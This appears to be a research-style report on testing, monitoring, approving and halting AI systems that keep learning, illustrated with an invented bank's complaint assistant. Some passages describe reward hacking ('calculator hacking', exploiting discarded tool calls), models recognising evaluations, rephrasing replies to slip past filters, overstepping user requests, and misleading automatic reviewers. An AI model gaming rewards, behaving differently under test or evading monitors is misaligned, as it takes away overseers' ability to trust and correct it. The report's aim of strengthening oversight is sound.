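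Comparing with the fixed reference also takes far fewer test requests than comparing with the predecessor. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting a single loss of 0.1 points from 99% would take about 163,000 test requests per version. Detecting a loss of two points, which would build up in about four days, takes only about 770. The comparison with the predecessor still helps to catch a sudden fall and show which update caused it, but a developer who used only that comparison would be testing nearly five times a day for a change too small to measure.

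### Limits on drift

Oxford AIGI proposes a drift limit, a maximum measurable distance between the model in use and the version that people evaluated. Crossing this limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The proposal is sensible but does not specify what to measure.

The distance between the two sets of weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Models P and Q had very different weights and identical behaviour, while one tiny step was enough to ruin the fragile Llama model. A limit on changes in behaviour is better, but an average can hide a dangerous change. If one test request in 100 is dangerous and the model's refusal rate on those requests falls from 99% to 49%, the average across all requests changes by only half a percentage point. The developer needs separate, tight limits for behaviour that must not change, such as refusals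 and checks before payments, and looser limits elsewhere, because a tight limit on everything would prevent the model from learning anything useful.

### Keeping some parts fixed

Oxford AIGI also proposes dividing a model into stable parts, which hold its safety behaviour, and parts that learn from use. Developers can already freeze a model's original weights and train a small add-on. They can then roll back the changes just by removing the add-on, which restores the original model exactly.

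Freezing the main model and training only an add-on doesn't guarantee that the model's conduct will stay the same, since every answer depends on both parts. Bakman and colleagues used this kind of add-on in the memorisation experiment, and even small ones could hold hidden responses. Putting the stable part outside the model would be safer. The invented bank's payment software enforces its £200 cap however the model's weights change. A frozen filter that screens replies is weaker protection, because if blocked replies reduce the reward, training may teach the model to rephrase them so that they get through, much as Composer learned to exploit discarded tool calls.

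### Checking the mechanism inside the model

Interpretability research tries to identify which patterns inside a network produce a given behaviour. If researchers knew the patterns behind refusal, software could check after each update whether they were still intact. Oxford AIGI compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected, instead of repeating the driving test. The software might check 50 patterns where a behavioural test would need thousands of prompts, and it could reveal damage before the model's answers changed. The theorem about black-box tests wouldn't apply, because anyone who could read the weights of P and Q would see that they differed.

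Detecting a change in the weights is much easier than knowing whether it's dangerous, especially when there are billions of them. Oxford AIGI accepts that current methods describe a fixed model and that nobody has mature tools for following a mechanism through repeated training. The pattern behind a refusal might also survive an update while other parts of the network learn to override it. For now, a developer could treat a failed internal check as an extra reason to stop an update, but shouldn't release an update because it passed the check.

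The developer can already run a cruder check by training a copy of the model on a sample of the next batch of feedback and testing the copy before deciding whether to go on. The sample has to resemble the real batch, because a trial step on maths problems would have missed almost all of the fault in the fragile Llama model.

### Releasing less often than the model trains

Cursor used short cycles to train each version on feedback about that same version, which doesn't require every customer to receive every version. A developer could give a new version every five hours to volunteers making up 5% of users, and release one version a week to everyone else. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then wrongly stop two or three of the 52 general releases each year. Experts could spend several days examining each candidate, and a fault that took two days to emerge would usually appear among the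 volunteers first.

The drawback is slower learning. With 5% of the users, the same amount of feedback takes twenty times as long to collect, and Jackson and colleagues stress that live training needs large batches because the signal is so noisy. Most customers would also wait up to a week for each improvement, though judging by Cursor's published gains, they would lose very little.

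## Testing a system that will keep changing

Suppose the invented bank tests its complaint assistant on 1 March, before the assistant has saved any notes, and gets good results. By 1 June the assistant has saved about 18,000 notes, and the March results describe a version that no longer exists. Running the full tests after every note would cost far too much. The bank can instead find out beforehand how the assistant tends to change with use, then retest it often enough to notice if it changes in some other way.

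Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study a system's trajectory, meaning the whole path its behaviour takes after release. They propose using simulated histories to explore how a system could change, and forecasting where a particular copy is heading.

### Behavioural profiles

A system's internal state includes every note and every weight, which is too much to evaluate directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a behavioural profile, much as a psychologist describes a person by a few lasting traits. The profile covers what the system can do (capabilities) and what it tends to do (propensities). At the invented bank, finding the right refund policy is a capability, and paying before checking the transaction record is a propensity. The profile excludes stored facts, such as a customer's phone number, as well as tools and permissions, though any of these can decide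 the outcome of a particular complaint.

The profile has to be broad because learning in one area can affect another. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. Getting better at one task can also make a system worse at others, so if the bank's assistant improves at fee complaints, staff should check that it still recognises fraud.

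### Simulated histories

Evaluators would find out which profiles a system can reach by running many copies of it through long series of interactions, away from real users. They could write the inputs beforehand, have simulated users react to the system's replies, or let the system choose what to do next. Each copy would learn from its history as it would in real use. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test every copy, and switch learning on again. They would keep learning off during the tests because, as Oxford AIGI warns, a system that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safe.

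Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since run a narrower experiment of this kind in *PATH-Bench*. They gave one model eight different memory systems and repeatedly gave it the same task, with 6 to 12 other tasks in between. Only the other tasks could change the agent's memory. They chose those tasks by whether seeing one solved example tended to help or hinder models on the repeated task.

Each agent did five helpful coding tasks as a warm-up, then 100 more tasks. When 70% of the 100 were helpful, five of the eight agents still did worse on the repeated task than they had just after the warm-up. When 70% were hindering, all eight did worse, by between 0.8 and 14.3 percentage points. In a preliminary test of four agents, reordering the same 50 tasks moved one agent from first place to last.

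A single test after the warm-up would therefore have overrated most of these agents. But Yang and colleagues measured ability, and *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) likewise rewards systems that improve with experience. Neither would reveal that an assistant was handling complaints faster because it had stopped checking before it paid.

### Forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues would use the simulated histories to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts a system's profile from its current state and the inputs it is likely to receive. Each history supplies examples of a state, what happened next and the resulting profile. The monitor should give probabilities and warn people when its forecasts are becoming unreliable. On a Monday, it might forecast a 30% chance that the bank's assistant will exceed the limit on wrong refunds by Friday, and staff could check the latest notes before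 then. Pacchiardi and colleagues' working example is much more limited. It predicts how a model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within one prompt.

OpenAI has tried a simpler way to forecast how a new version of a model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these counts with the new model's behaviour. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts got it right in 7.

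Forecasts of the exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that had appeared in an earlier version. The actual rate was 35.2. The bank could use the same method on its own past complaints whenever the developer releases a model. But the method tests one reply at a time, so it can't predict how the assistant will behave after three months of saving notes.

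### Small differences and stable end states

Forecasting works only if similar states lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small initial difference *d*₀ between two copies grows roughly as

*d*ₜ ≈ *d*₀*e*^(λ*t*)

where *t* is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference doubles every week. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about 3.3 weeks, because 2^3.3 ≈ 10. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that systems that keep learning could behave like this, and that randomness in their replies would not prevent it.

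In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini, a small older model, its own output for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended with clearly different kinds of text about 35% of the time. The difference came from random word choice, which isn't chaos in the strict sense but still makes any single run hard to predict. Kaplanski also inserted 400 tokens of new text partway through. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs moved away from their original kind of text and hadn't returned by the end. When it kept everything, that share rose to about half, so the disturbance was more likely to last with a longer memory.

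*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a small share of biased memories could affect an agent's tool use almost as much as a store full of them. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos inside language models as they produce text, though this doesn't show that their behaviour over months of use is chaotic.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends to stay in. Suppose the bank's assistant receives several false claims in its first week and saves notes about checking records. Those notes make it check more, which produces more such notes. Another copy receives only honest claims at first, learns to pay quickly, and reinforces that habit. Evaluators who saw only careful copies would not know that the careless pattern was possible.

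Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found patterns of this kind in 20-turn debates between two copies of the same model. Across 20 topics, each model's final replies tended towards a style of its own, and repeated runs ended similarly. This is encouraging because it may be possible to predict where a conversation will end without predicting every step. But the experiment doesn't show that each model has only one such pattern. When paired, different models drew each other away from their usual styles, so the outcome also depended on the partner.

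Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend choosing ways of learning that avoid both obstacles. One option is a contractive update rule, under which the differences between two copies shrink over time. Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, or have software pause or reverse its learning when forecasts become unreliable. The expiry dates on the bank's notes work a little like a contractive rule, because two copies that differ by one note become alike again when the note expires, unless it has already influenced other notes.

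### Objections to the proposal

Perhaps no general-purpose system that keeps learning can avoid chaos and multiple attractors, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that nobody can know without trying to build and test such systems. That is reasonable, but by their own argument, tests can prove a danger exists by finding one history that goes wrong, and can't rule out a bad history that nobody tried, even after a thousand good ones. For a system that handles money, a firm limit on what it can learn is more dependable than a good set of simulations.

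They also argue that current methods are not enough. Filters can block plainly harmful replies, but may miss a new tendency or catch it too late. Developers fine-tune models and try to provoke bad behaviour before release, but these tests don't account for what is known about how a particular system will be used. Users can also build agents that no developer has tested, so they see trajectory testing as part of what is needed.

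Another objection is that researchers already know how to test narrow systems after every learning step. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that such testing is impossible when a general system learns separately for each user. This is convincing for ChatGPT but less so for the bank, which has a single assistant with a fairly narrow job and can test it much more often.

### A trajectory test for the invented bank

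The bank starts with 15 identical copies of its assistant, each with an empty memory store, and splits them into three groups of five. Each copy handles 100 simulated complaints a day for 90 simulated days. Another model plays the customers, using real complaints with names and account details removed. Each group receives a different kind of customer.

| Customers | What they do | A fixed question that could reveal a problem |
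|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Complain about the usual things in the usual proportions | Will the assistant still refund a genuine double charge? |
| Mistaken | Often report, in good faith, charges that never happened | Will it check the transaction record before paying? |
| Manipulative | Mention the same false rule in many separate complaints, such as "staff always waive this fee" | Will it waive the fee for a new customer who hasn't mentioned the rule? |

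On day 0 and every 15 days afterward, staff stop the copies from saving notes and ask each one the same 300 questions. The payment tool is a dummy throughout. The copies are all identical on day 0, so any differences between their first answers come from chance, and staff should allow for that much variation in later results. The ordinary group is also a comparison for the other two, because its copies accumulate notes without being misled.

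Each copy has to write its own notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests supply a ready-made history, and that such tests can show whether a system uses the history but usually not whether it learned anything new. The bank should also vary the order of the complaints and leave gaps between some customers' visits, two of the variations that *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends.

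If one copy checks records on day 45 but not on day 60, staff can search the 15 days of notes in between for the cause. They can remove a suspicious note and ask the question again. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an automatic version of this comparison that measures how a stored memory changes an agent's next action and the eventual outcome.

The 15 copies handle 135,000 complaints and answer 31,500 fixed questions. If a simulated complaint costs 10p, including the model that plays the customer, and a fixed question costs 5p, the total is about £15,000. Running the test for each of the developer's three releases a year would cost £45,000. Employees would also have to approve some of the copies' notes. If one note in 20 would affect all customers, as in real use, they would have 1,350 to approve, which would take more than 110 hours at five minutes each. The bank could have a model approve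 them instead, but the results would then depend on how well the model imitated its staff.

Even at this price, the test can't rule out a high failure rate. If all five copies in a group behave well, the bank can be 95% confident only that fewer than 45% of such histories would lead a copy to behave badly. Asking each copy more questions would measure that copy more precisely but wouldn't add any histories. To bring the figure below 5%, the bank would need to test 59 histories and see good behaviour after every one, which would take 531,000 complaints and £53,000 for one group.

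The simulated stores also hold only a tenth as many notes as the real one would after 90 days. Simulated customers don't lose real money, and they may not discover the tricks that real customers will. They can't show how the assistant affects people, because a model acting distressed is not evidence that a customer would be distressed. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

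The test is still worth running before the bank lets notes from one customer affect another customer. It is likely to expose common failures, and a failure in even one of the 15 histories would be a strong reason to change the memory rules.

### Linking a test to the version in use

A bank that rents its model also needs to know that the model it tested is the one answering its customers. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined whether outsiders can establish this from public documentation. It covered seven model developers and six companies that host models, and looked for three things:

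- an exact version for the system that the developer evaluated
- an identifier that tells users of the programming interface which version is answering them
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow earlier safety claims

None of the 13 documented the full link. The paper also reports four small probes of how much behaviour can vary. They covered replies that steer away from a risky request without refusing it, differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one service, and answers to questions repeated over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness.

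Behaviour varied in all these respects, but the probes can't identify the cause, which might be new weights, a filter, or the way a company runs the model. An outsider can't tell which without the missing public documentation. That gap doesn't prove that a company has no internal records or that it switched models.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found much the same in a separate sample of nine developers. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also use, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to trace an answer back to the evaluation of the version that produced it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

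Even an exact version name may not be enough to identify a system. *The name is not the model* found that two routes to Google's Gemini differed in what they refused, though both reported the same dated version.

A better link between a test and the version tested is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each model version by a content hash, a code calculated from the files themselves. Someone who records the hash during a test can later check whether the files have changed. The invented bank can do this for its instruction file, tool settings and shared notes, but it can't calculate a hash for model weights it never receives.

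For the rented model, the bank should request a fixed version and send it the same set of prompts every day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that does this continuously and uses statistics to distinguish real changes from chance. The bank should get the developer's permission for this testing in its contract, because Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers' terms restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

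### What users can know about a change

A perfect record of versions would help the bank's analysts more than the employees who take over difficult complaints. Those employees may still not understand why the assistant's answers have changed. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity and describe three ways it can happen. The relevant information may not have been recorded, the people who need it may be unable to get it in time, or it may be too technical or detailed for them to use. For example, a doctor in an emergency has no time to read the documentation for an update.

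An employee on the complaints team who learns that the content hash has changed still doesn't know whether the assistant has started missing a kind of fraud. A more useful notice might read, "Since Tuesday the assistant passes on fewer card disputes under £50, so check these yourself." To write it, someone has to compare the assistant's old and new behaviour on cases that matter to the team.

Ferrario and Hatherley also discuss update compatibility, which means designing updates to preserve the behaviour people depend on. The bank could require every new version to pass on the same kinds of fraud case as before, even if its wording and speed improve. This would sometimes delay a better version, but employees wouldn't have to relearn when to trust the assistant.

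### Giving test results an expiry date

Oxford AIGI compares an evaluation of a system that keeps learning to something with a half-life, and wants evaluators to report how long their results remain valid. To estimate this, the bank needs to measure how fast behaviour changes. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure for two consecutive versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as paying, refusing or passing the complaint to staff. *D* is the probability that the next version chooses a different type for the same request. If the old and new versions each make ten wrong refunds in 1,000 test complaints, but on different complaints, their scores are identical even though they differ on at least 20 complaints, so *D* is at least 2%.

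*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) similarly compares versions case by case, because an update can improve the overall safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had fixed. *D* alone doesn't show whether the changes are improvements or harms, so someone has to inspect the changed cases. *D* also doesn't count replies that become ruder or less accurate while the outcome stays the same.

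Suppose that each week the assistant changes 2% of the outcomes that still match the original test, and none change back. After *w* weeks, the share that still matches is 0.98ʷ. Half would still match after about 34 weeks, but if the bank accepts changes in no more than 5% of outcomes, the test result is valid for only about two and a half weeks.

Change is rarely so steady. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested, for example, suddenly became much less safe. The bank should therefore treat the date as a deadline for retesting, and retest sooner if certain events occur. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a full evaluation, a smaller measured drift would require updated documentation, and a new system prompt or filter would at least require disclosure.

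| The bank's test result | When it expires |
|---|---|
| Rate of wrong refunds | After two weeks, or sooner if staff approve 100 new shared notes |
| Results of the 90-day simulation | When the model, the memory rules or the tools change |
| The payment software enforces the £200 cap | When anyone changes that software |

The last result can stay valid for years because the assistant's learning doesn't affect the payment software.

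When a test result expires, staff should rerun the old questions and add some based on recent complaints, since the old ones won't cover a new kind of fraud. They also need a rule for what happens if nobody reruns the test. The simplest rule is that on the expiry date the assistant loses its permission to pay refunds and passes refund complaints to staff until someone reruns the test.

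## Approving actions, monitoring use and undoing harm

Between tests, the invented bank's assistant takes about 30,000 actions a month, counting one action (a reply, payment or referral) per complaint. The bank can ask a person to approve an action before it happens, or use software to watch for harmful ones. It also needs a way to stop the assistant and repair any damage. These safeguards apply to actions, so they can work whether a harmful action results from an instruction, a note, a tool or new weights. But most of them depend on people paying attention, which they do badly when nearly everything they see is harmless.

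### How people approve actions

The best evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

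A separate model that automatically reviews commands blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was about to make this reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than they would on their own projects. Low stakes alone wouldn't explain why they got worse as the session went on, though boredom with paid work might.

People did better in a short test with clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Their job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers, because the requests were in plain language and more than a third of them overstepped.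 Some of the oversteps were also fairly harmless. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Yan let another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about. The share of oversteps this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who reviewed every action. The reason is unclear, and Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment. Still, the bank should note that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

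The wording of a request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. It cites automatic approval by users who didn't want to answer hundreds of requests in 80 of these reports, and requests that told the user too little in 31. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly finds that products give people the most information about file edits and whole plans, and the least about single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Some may simply prefer a different plan, but they have at least read the one they rejected.

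As people gain experience with an AI agent, they tend to monitor its work more instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These interruptions suggest that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they aren't evidence that those users catch dangerous actions. Their most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing technical details.

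Software can misread these habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. They also recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. When an employee of the invented bank rejects a £200 refund, the software should ask whether the employee means that this customer has no valid claim or that the assistant should never pay claims of this kind.

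### Which actions still need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the safest and sends the rest to a person.

Reversibility will be less useful for deciding which actions need approval at a bank than it is in programming. Of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the bank's assistant does all day. The bank therefore has to decide mainly by how much harm an action could do.

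| Action by the invented assistant | Can the bank undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo | The assistant |
| Refund up to £200 that the bank's records support | Partly, since the customer may have spent the money | The assistant, after an automatic check |
| Reject a report of fraud | Partly, since the customer may give up | An employee |
| Send account details to a new address | No | An employee |
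| Close an account | Only with difficulty | The assistant has no tool for this |

If 1% of actions need the employees' approval, they will have ten decisions a day and can spend ten minutes on each. Each request should show what the action would do, the evidence for taking it and whether the bank could reverse it, not just a line such as "Approve reply 20417?"

An automatic reviewer can handle much of the rest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by coding agents, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user, but a separate agent reviewed them instead and denied seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

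That saves a great deal of attention, but the reviewer makes mistakes. It denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they caution that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

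Real mistakes can be harder to catch than artificial ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the tool's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded what a user wanted. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In the bank's case, a customer who writes "just sort it out" hasn't agreed to a new address on the account.

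This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. The bank should copy that design, except that its reviewer needs to check payments against the bank's own records and policy, whatever the customer has written. Claude Code treats its user as the person with authority, but a bank's customer may be trying to deceive the assistant.

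Employees may also become worse at reviewing as the assistant takes over their work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that doing a task keeps people able to judge it, and recommends regular practice without AI. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though they could have checked. The bank could give each reviewer a few complaints a week without the assistant's proposed answer. This would keep reviewers in practice and show how often they agree with the assistant when they haven't seen its answer.

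### Why most alarms are false

A monitor is software that examines what a system does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Suppose that three of the assistant's 30,000 monthly actions are seriously harmful, such as sending one customer's transactions to another. (Wrong refunds are much more common, and the bank can estimate their rate from a sample.) The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will then catch 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 harmful actions a month and raise 0.01 × 29,997 ≈ 300 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

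2.7 / (2.7 + 300) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. The monitor is right about 99% of harmless actions, but there are ten thousand times as many of those as harmful ones.

At ten minutes per alarm, the work takes about 50 hours a month, or a third of a full-time job. That is roughly 19 hours for each harmful action the monitor finds, and a bank can afford to pay someone for that time. It is harder to keep that person alert through more than a hundred false alarms in a row. If the employee recognised harmful actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the bank would find about one every three months instead of 2.7 a month. Reading alarms is a different task from approving commands, so the employee could do much better, but the bank has to measure the employee's accuracy as well as the monitor's.

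Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more harmful actions. The second row below uses the error rates of Anthropic's earlier reviewer, which falsely blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Those rates come from coding, so they only illustrate what a bank might achieve.

| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a month | Real alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
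|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 300 | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| 83% | 0.4% | 120 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 3 | 2.7 | 47% |

Until it has a monitor as good as the one in the last row, the bank can make false alarms less disruptive. An alarm could hold the action and pass the complaint to staff, who would answer it as usual without seeing what the assistant had planned. They wouldn't have to stay suspicious through a long series of alarms, though the customer would get a slower reply. The assistant already passes on 30% of complaints, or 9,000 a month, so another 300 would add only about 3% to the staff's work. Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms in a similar way, because a blocked agent usually just tries another approach.

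### Checking the monitor

The bank has to plant harmful test cases to measure the monitor's catch rate, because it can't learn the rate from real use. It expects only 36 seriously harmful actions a year and won't hear about all of those that the monitor misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged actions would hardly help, since only about one in 100,000 would be harmful. If the bank plants 29 cases and the monitor catches them all, the bank can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of similar cases.

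OpenAI tested a new monitor by replaying some situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and that the ones they missed were of low severity. Old incidents are a good source of test cases, but engineers may have designed the monitor with them in mind, so the tests should also include cases that the monitor's designers haven't seen.

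Having a monitor review the same case several times can show whether it is unreliable. When Cursor tested its automatic reviewer, a case that the reviewer allowed six times and blocked four usually meant that the reviewer's instructions were unclear. Small models can be especially poor judges. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, asked four of them whether AI answers met legal and accessibility requirements, using 49 cases with reference answers. They agreed with the reference between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models should do better. Dussert sensibly suggests sending a case to a person when several judges disagree, but this can't catch a mistake that all the judges make.

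A monitor built on a language model has its own instructions and weights, which can change. The bank needs to record the monitor's version and retest it after each change, as it does for the assistant.

### Official guidance and the NIST proof

As Dussert points out, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must also collect information about its performance after release. But the Act doesn't specify an acceptable rate of false alarms or how many people should read the alarms. These duties don't apply yet, and they probably wouldn't cover the invented assistant.

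In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued that AI security needs continuous monitoring and updating because no fixed set of guardrails (rules and filters that block forbidden requests) can stop every attack. The argument rests on a proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025). The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

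The proof treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It then considers statements of this form about a forbidden prompt *x*:

"Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*."

For any length *n*, only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always add harmless words to an existing one. Therefore, for some forbidden prompts, it is true that no program of length *n* or less outputs them. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for every *n*. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of one, and then output its prompt. For a large enough *n*, that program would be shorter than *n*, which contradicts the statement. So the checker cannot verify some true statements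 about forbidden prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that produces a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without computing that length. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack. The conclusion is still plausible for filters that have to accept ordinary language, since people have kept finding ways around them.

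The result covers only deliberate attacks through prompts, not ordinary mistakes or behavioural drift. It doesn't show how common successful attacks are or how to find them. It also doesn't mean that every limit will fail, since the payment software's £200 cap doesn't depend on interpreting a customer's words.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails often, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. This is good advice with or without the theorem, but it creates more work for the people reviewing changes, because every guardrail update is another change to the system. A filter that blocks a newly discovered trick might also block customers who describe a real fraud in similar words, so the bank has to run its regression test on the assistant with the new filter.

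### Stopping the assistant

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents failures before or during use, from oversight, which includes finding and correcting them afterwards. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. At the invented bank, an alarm at midnight cannot prevent harm if nobody can act on it until nine in the morning.

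According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 require it to halt a process that causes a security alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

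The bank's assistant handles a complaint every 86 seconds on average, so if stopping it takes 35 seconds, it will usually handle at most one more. Waiting 30 minutes for someone to check an alarm would let through about 21, and waiting 16 hours for the office to reopen would let through nearly 670. The bank should therefore work on noticing problems sooner, because a faster switch would make little difference.

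Halting the whole assistant after every unresolved alarm would be excessive when almost all alarms are false. The bank can keep the suspicious action on hold and reserve a wider halt for a cluster of alarms. If ten false alarms a day were spread randomly, three would fall within the same clock hour about once every five days, and five would do so less than once a year. A rule that halts payments after five alarms in an hour would rarely trigger by accident, but it could miss a fault that causes one harmful action a day.

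A halt can also be partial. Anthropic makes Claude Code return to manual approval after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The bank could disconnect the refund tool, or stop the assistant from saving notes, and still let it answer simple questions. Switching everything off would send staff 1,000 complaints a day instead of the usual 300. The bank should rehearse a full shutdown at a quiet time, partly to find out whether enough employees can still do the work without the assistant.

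### Finding which change caused the harm

Once the assistant has stopped, staff need to know what to fix. With the 2018 classifier, the newest weights were the obvious place to look, but the assistant's bad decisions can come from any of its four routes of change or a combination of them.

The bank's log of which notes the assistant read should therefore also record the versions of the model, instruction file and tool settings behind each action, the monitor's verdict on the action, and the name of anyone who approved it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* describes similar logs at OpenAI, covering users' prompts, approval decisions and network activity. They are meant to show why an agent acted as well as what it did. The assistant must not be able to edit its own log. Asking the assistant to explain itself can't replace the log,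 since its explanation might be wrong.

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells 12 fraud victims that they have missed the deadline for a claim. All 12 decisions used version 152 of the instruction file, but so did the decisions on the other 3,988 complaints in those four days. The log also records that the assistant read a note saying "customers must dispute card payments within 60 days" for only 50 complaints, including all 12. The note was correct for one kind of dispute but left out the exception for fraud.

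The note seems the most likely cause, but it had been in the store for a month without causing trouble. Staff therefore disconnect the tools and rerun the 12 complaints ten times each under four conditions.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction version 151 | 0 wrong answers in 120 | 2 in 120 |
| Instruction version 152 | 1 in 120 | 97 in 120 |

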